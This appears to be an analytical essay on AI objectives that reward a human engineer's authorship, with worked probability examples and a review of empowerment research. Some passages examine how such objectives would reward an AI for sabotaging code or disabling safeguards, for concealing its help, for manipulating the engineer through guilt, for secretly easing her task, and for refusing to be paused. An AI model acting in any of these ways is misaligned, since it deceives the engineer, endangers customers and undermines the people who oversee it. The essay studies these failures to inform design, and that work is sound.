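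Turning down help can increase the blame a person gets for failing. In the last experiment by Wu and colleagues, blue sometimes cleared the way for red in two rounds running. Red used the cleared path in the first round and reached the star, but took a different route in the second and failed. Participants rated red's responsibility for these failures at 75.7 and blue's at 29.5. Across the experiment, which also included rounds where blue got in the way, people who had seen the first round expected red to learn from blue's behavior, and they blamed red much more than people who had not seen it, at 72.7 against 44.0. An engineer who ignores a helpful AI and ships a broken program might face the same criticism. But ignoring a standby AI rarely leads to a broken program, because the AI steps in anyway.

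None of these experiments had people do a job themselves with an AI ready to finish it. The builders in the village never find out how many replacements they have, and the participants only rate the builders. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an engineer with an AI on standby would work more slowly, check less carefully or take less pride in a repair she completed alone.

A direct test would also need care in choosing whom to compare. Suppose that 90 out of 100 engineers fix the fault when there is no AI, and only 60 out of 100 do so when one is ready to step in. Those 60 may be the keenest engineers, who would have been prouder than average in either group, so they could report as much pride as the 90 even if the AI reduced it. The comparison therefore has to include everyone who had an AI behind them, including the 40 who left the fault to it. Another solution is to choose a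 task that nearly everyone completes with or without the AI. The AI could then affect how people work and how they feel about the result, but not who ends up in the comparison.

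## Writing an objective that leaves the outcome to the human

A company that wants its engineer to be the author of her releases could write this into the AI's objective, so that the objective rewards her authorship as well as a working program. The AI's behavior then depends on which kind of authorship the objective rewards.

### Rewarding the difference she makes

Now suppose the engineer can fail. If she tries, she repairs the fault with probability 0.8, and the AI succeeds with probability 0.99 if it has to step in. Without the AI, the release works with probability 0.8 if she tries and 0 if she doesn't. With the AI armed, the release works with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998 if she tries and 0.99 if she doesn't. Arming the AI prevents nearly every failure, but it reduces how much her trying raises the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.008.

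The company therefore gives the AI this objective, where w is the weight on counterfactual authorship:

score = chance of success + w × difference her trying makes

If she tries every morning, the AI can score

- 0.998 + 0.008w by staying armed, or
- 0.8 + 0.8w by standing down.

The two are equal at w = 0.25. Above that weight the AI stands down, and one release in five fails instead of one in 500. The customers bear the extra failures for the sake of her authorship, without having been asked.

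The AI's reliability has no effect on the threshold. If she succeeds with probability p and the AI with probability r, arming the AI adds (1 − p)r to the chance of success and takes pr away from the difference she makes. Both amounts are proportional to r, so the AI stands down whenever w is greater than (1 − p)/p. For a beginner who succeeds half the time, the threshold is 1, so at w = 0.5 the AI would back up the beginner every morning but never the expert, who would fail one morning in five. If the AI could choose to be only 50 per cent reliable, that choice would never score higher than the better of full backup and no backup.

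A worse flaw is that the objective can reward the AI for sabotage. A sound program scores 1, because it works whatever the engineer does. If the AI puts a fault into the program and stands down, the score is 0.8 + 0.8w, which is greater than 1 once w passes 0.25. The threshold is the same as before because the formula gives a sound program the same score as a faulty one with a perfect backup. So any weight large enough to make the AI withhold its help is also large enough to make it break things for her to fix. The AI would gain in the same way by disabling other safeguards, such as a colleague's check of the program at five to twelve. A designer can forbid adding faults and disabling safeguards, but then has to think of everything else that would make the engineer more necessary.

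### Rewarding the repairs she makes

Rewarding productive authorship looks safer. Let v be the weight on the chance that her repair actually brings about the working release. If the AI waits until she has had her chance, it scores 0.998 + 0.8v when armed and 0.8 + 0.8v when it stands down, so being armed scores 0.198 higher at every value of v. The AI also has a reason not to start at five past eleven, because its own repair would add nothing to the second term.

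The AI may even wait too long. Suppose that starting at 11:58 instead of 11:50 would raise her chance of success to 0.85 but lower the AI's to 0.6. The chance of a working release would drop to 0.94, but the later start would still score higher if v is above 1.16.

The AI can also raise the score by influencing the engineer. Suppose, with invented figures, that she tries the repair on half of all mornings when she knows about the AI, and on 95 per cent of them when she thinks she has no backup. By hiding, the AI raises the chance of a working release only from 0.994 to 0.998, but it raises the chance that the repair is hers from 0.4 to 0.76. Any positive v therefore rewards concealment. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) considers this trick of pretending that no help will come and then helping anyway. He rejects it because people want to steer their own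 lives, not merely to believe that they do. The trick deceives the engineer about whether her repair was needed, even though the repair really is her own work.

The AI could also push her into finishing. It might send reminders, cancel her other meetings, or mention how disappointed the customers would be. The formula gives the highest score to a repair she makes at two in the morning out of guilt, because it has no term for whether she wanted the job. At the extreme, the AI would make her decide to do it, as Black is prepared to do in Frankfurt's example.

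The AI could also secretly make the task easier. Overnight, it replaces a subtle fault with a misspelled variable name, or sets her editor to suggest the right line as soon as she starts typing. Her chance of success rises to nearly 1, and she goes home believing that she solved a hard problem. Much of this would be good tooling if done openly, so the flaw is partly the secrecy. But the formula also doesn't limit how much easier the AI can make the task. The AI could write the whole patch and leave her one key to press. Her keystroke would then be an actual cause of the release, and if no backup is armed, the release would depend on it completely. The objective from the previous section would give this arrangement its highest possible score, 1 + w. Both objectives reward her act for bringing about the result, regardless of how much of the work she did.

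A designer could instead leave these matters out of the score and restrict what the AI may do. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses only among actions compatible with the person's consent, her stated boundaries and safety limits. This would rule out hiding unless she had asked for it, as people ask a friend to keep the answers to a quiz out of sight. The restriction would be harder to apply to steering, because the designer would still have to say how often the engineer would have tried if the AI had left her alone, and which reminders count as leaving her alone.

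### Influence in bits

Most research on AI that leaves people in control uses *empowerment*, a measure of influence that the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The *mutual information* between a person's action and its result is the number of bits that an observer who sees only the result learns about the action. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways the person might choose her actions.

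Go back for a moment to an engineer whose repairs always work. With no backup, a working release reveals that she acted and a failed one that she didn't, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With a backup of reliability r, a working release reveals very little, because it would probably have worked anyway. The maximum is then

log₂(1 + (1 − r) × r^(r/(1 − r)))

This is about 0.32 bits at r = 0.5, 0.055 at r = 0.9 and 0.005 at r = 0.99, and it falls to 0 for a perfect backup. To convey 0.055 bits at r = 0.9, she would have to skip about 37 per cent of mornings, but the calculation uses that rate only to measure her influence and doesn't assume she skips that often. For the engineer who succeeds four times in five, arming the AI cuts her empowerment from about 0.62 bits to about 0.002.

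As with the but-for test, these figures depend on how finely we describe the result. If the result includes whose patch is in the program, the engineer whose repairs always work has 1 bit at every value of r. An AI that maximised this version could stay armed without lowering her figure, but she would influence only which patch the customers get.

### Assistants built to empower people

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to help people without guessing their goals, by adding an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, a robot can clear a path or carry the person through, but only clearing a path leaves the person as the main actor.

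In one simulation, blocks surround a person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know which square the person wants to reach. When it maximised empowerment, the person got there in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal also succeeded every time when one of its two candidates was correct. But it succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials when the true goal was missing from its list, sometimes because it put a block on the square the person wanted. The empowering assistant was slower, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.57 for goal inference at its best.

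Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. Successful landings rose from 17 to 33 per cent when the copilot's reward included a bonus for empowerment. The bonus roughly approximated empowerment by measuring the spread of positions the craft reached when the program tried random moves, and it mostly taught the copilot to steady the craft. Participants rated their control higher with this copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing reduces empowerment because a craft on the ground can no longer go to many places. An AI with the same objective might similarly keep an engineer's release almost ready indefinitely.

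In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the theoretical maximum with *effective empowerment*, the influence people have when they behave as they actually do, which is easier to estimate from data. They paired their assistant with a program that imitated human players in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues. In another kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one too. It followed the partner's lead even though finishing the dish in a second, nearly full pot would have been more efficient.

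Like Douer and Meyer's entropy ratio, effective empowerment gives odd results for dependable people. If the engineer repairs the fault every morning without exception, her effective empowerment over whether the release works is 0, with or without a backup, and it would rise above 0 only if she became less reliable.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, their objective guarantees people a certain amount of what they want. The proof assumes that a person's possible wants are spread evenly over all future states. But an engineer is more likely to want a working release than a broken one, and much of what a backup takes away from her is the ability to let the release fail. Myers and colleagues also warn that choosing often means giving up options. A family that has a child can visit fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having one for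 that reason. Myers and colleagues did not test their method on real people.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming, which is close to the engineer's own work. They trained an assistant that suggests code while someone types. The training data were stretches of existing programs, each cut off where a language model could no longer predict the next part with enough confidence. The assistant therefore learns to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

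When another language model played the programmer, the cut-off rule raised the rate of correct solutions by 192 per cent on average over an assistant fine-tuned on the same programs without it. In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made about a third fewer suggestions, each about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues did not ask participants whether the finished program felt more like their own.

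This assistant divides the work in almost the opposite way from a standby AI, because it does the predictable part first. If her repair is routine, most of it is predictable, so an assistant trained this way would write it for her, no matter how much she enjoys routine repairs.

### Influence over what

A designer still has a reason to use empowerment, because it detects a loss that simpler measures miss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions no longer influence whether it comes about. When the AI is armed, the engineer is worse off by empowerment, even though she is better off by a measure of reachability because a working release is more attainable.

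Yang and colleagues used the measure to study bystanders. They trained assistants to empower one simulated person in grid worlds where a second person also moved around. The second person lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. An AI that protects one engineer's authorship could similarly keep the interesting faults from her colleagues.

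But empowerment counts all influence equally. If the AI gives the engineer a thousand colour schemes for the page that announces the release, choosing among them gives her about 10 bits of influence, ten times as much as deciding whether the program works. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer that kind of offer to one that would let a person reach every goal she might have. Empowerment also counts influence that works against her. If the program worked only when she left it alone and broke whenever she repaired it, the result would still reveal what she had done, so she would still have 1 bit of influence.

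Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability C that she would reach it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. They define her power as the logarithm of the sum of C² over all these goals, though the exponent can be any number greater than 1. The AI does not have to know which goal she has.

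Whether arming the AI increases or reduces the engineer's power depends on which goals are on the list. If we ignore the discount and list two goals, a working release and a failed one, the sum without the AI is 0.8² + 1² = 1.64. The second term is 1² because she can always make the release fail by doing nothing. Arming the AI lowers the sum to 0.998² + 0.01², or about 0.996, so it reduces her power. If we remove the failed release from the list, arming the AI raises the sum from 0.64 to 0.996 and so increases her power. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, so the list must cover a failed release, though perhaps only as part of a broader goal.

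We can also add the goal she wants most, a release that works because of her own repair. Her chance of reaching it is 0.8 with or without the AI, as long as the AI waits, but would be lower if the AI started at five past eleven. This is productive authorship again, but in a form that is harder to exploit. C is the chance that she would succeed *if* she pursued the goal, so the AI gains nothing by pushing her to pursue it, though it would still gain by secretly making the task easier.

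*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists other risks of objectives like this, including AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused. Pausing the standby AI lowers the engineer's chance of a working release from 0.998 to 0.8, so an AI scored on what she can attain has a reason to refuse to be paused. To discourage dependence, the paper suggests making the AI assume that it may at some point start acting at random or even against people. Such an AI would have a reason to keep the engineer in practice.

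Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment or power over goals is a safe objective by itself. They compared these two measures, and a third that records how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal, in small random environments. The scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

### Four forms of standby

Instead of using weights, a designer can also change when the AI is allowed to act. The *automatic* form is the standby AI described so far. A *delayed* form waits until, say, half past twelve. The engineer then fully determines whether the release works by noon, but not whether it works by one o'clock. The release will be late on about one morning in five, which may be acceptable for a photo app.

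With help *on request*, the AI helps only if she asks. If she neither repairs the fault nor asks, the release fails. If she tries and asks when she gets stuck, the release works with probability 0.998. The outcome therefore depends on her again, and she has more control over it than she had without an AI. Her empowerment is about 0.99 bits, compared with 0.62 without the AI.

The outcome now depends on her choosing it, but still hardly depends on her own effort. If she asked at nine o'clock and went for a walk, the release would work with probability 0.99. Trying to repair it herself first raises this by 0.008, exactly as much as with the automatic form.

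In the last form, the AI does the repair automatically unless she switches it off. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), which is about writing with AI, cites earlier work arguing that people should be able to adjust how much initiative a system takes, and a switch is the simplest way to let them. If she can switch the AI back on at 11:49, she effectively has help on request and still doesn't need to do the repair herself. If it can't be switched back on before noon, her effort matters as much as it would without an AI.

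| Form of standby | Release works if she does nothing | Release works if she tries | What her own effort adds | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 bits |
| Automatic | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.002 bits |
| Delayed, judged at noon | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 bits |
| Delayed, judged at one o'clock | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.002 bits |
| On request | 0 | 0.998, if she asks when stuck | 0.008 more than asking at once | 0.99 bits |
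| Disarmed until noon | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 bits |

Help on request also fails when nobody can ask for it. If the engineer is ill on one morning in 50 and no one else notices the fault, an automatic AI would almost certainly have saved ten releases in 500 that instead fail. The switch raises a different problem, because other people bear the risk she takes when she disarms the AI. A company might reasonably let her do so only for releases that it can repeat in the afternoon.

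### Help that is always there

If the program controls infusion pumps, the case for an automatic AI is very strong. In 1,000 releases, the engineer alone would let about 200 faults through. With the AI as a backup, only two would get through. Patients have not agreed to run the extra risk so that she can feel needed. The first objective can allow for this if we multiply the value of success. If a working release counts a thousand times as much, the AI stands down only when w is above 250 instead of 0.25. But the designer has to get that multiplier right for every program, and it's simpler to exempt the dangerous ones. Even Yudkowsky, who worries about too much help, says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as someone did.

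He worries about the rest of life, where he says a powerful helper can do harm in two ways. It can remove the links between a person's choices and what she gets, or people can trust in its help so firmly that they stop using their own strength. His evidence for the second, more an impression than a finding, is that some children of very rich parents never become strong, though he adds that this doesn't happen to every overhelped child.

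He illustrates the first with an AI that wants you to earn at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one view, you did 99.975 per cent of the work. On another, your effort made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. A second AI gives everybody $1,000,000 whatever they do, and you end up with $1,999,750. It has helped you far more, but by Yudkowsky's second view it has interfered less, since every dollar you earned added to your total.

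The standby AI is a more extreme version of the first helper. Once you have the $250, you still have to earn the rest, so the second view has to rely on what the AI would have predicted. The standby AI waits to see what is missing and supplies it without predicting anything, so the engineer's effort is unnecessary even while she is working.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that people should care about what a helper does, not the reasoning behind it. On this view, $250 from an AI that calculated your shortfall is no worse than $250 from one that didn't. A commenter on the essay gives what seems to be the right answer, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This test doesn't require inspecting the AI's reasoning, and the weight w rewards the same quantity.

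Yudkowsky suggests that the least harmful kind of help may be a world with better rules, stable enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. For the engineer, such an AI would improve her tools every night and never touch the fault. Suppose that better tests and clearer error messages raise her chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95. With no backup, the first objective gives 0.95 + 0.95w, which is higher than the score for an armed AI when w is above about 0.05. A designer who cares even slightly about the difference the engineer makes should therefore consider improving her tools before arming or disarming a backup. She would still fail five times in 100, which is too often for an infusion pump.

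The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology can do everything that people now do. He distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which people lose their jobs but fill their time with other activities, from *deep redundancy*, in which those activities also lose much of their point because there is always an easier way to get their benefits. An AI that repairs one fault makes the engineer redundant only for a morning. But if similar help is available for her cooking, her exercise and raising her children, she can't solve the problem by finding something else to be needed for.

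Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes in such a world if they adopted goals that include their own effort, as the players of a game do. The engineer's wish to fix the fault herself is a goal of this kind. No AI can achieve it for her, and an AI that waits until she has finished doesn't stop her from achieving it. But players have usually agreed on the stakes of their game. If she also wants the customers to rely on her, the AI has to be off, and she needs their agreement.
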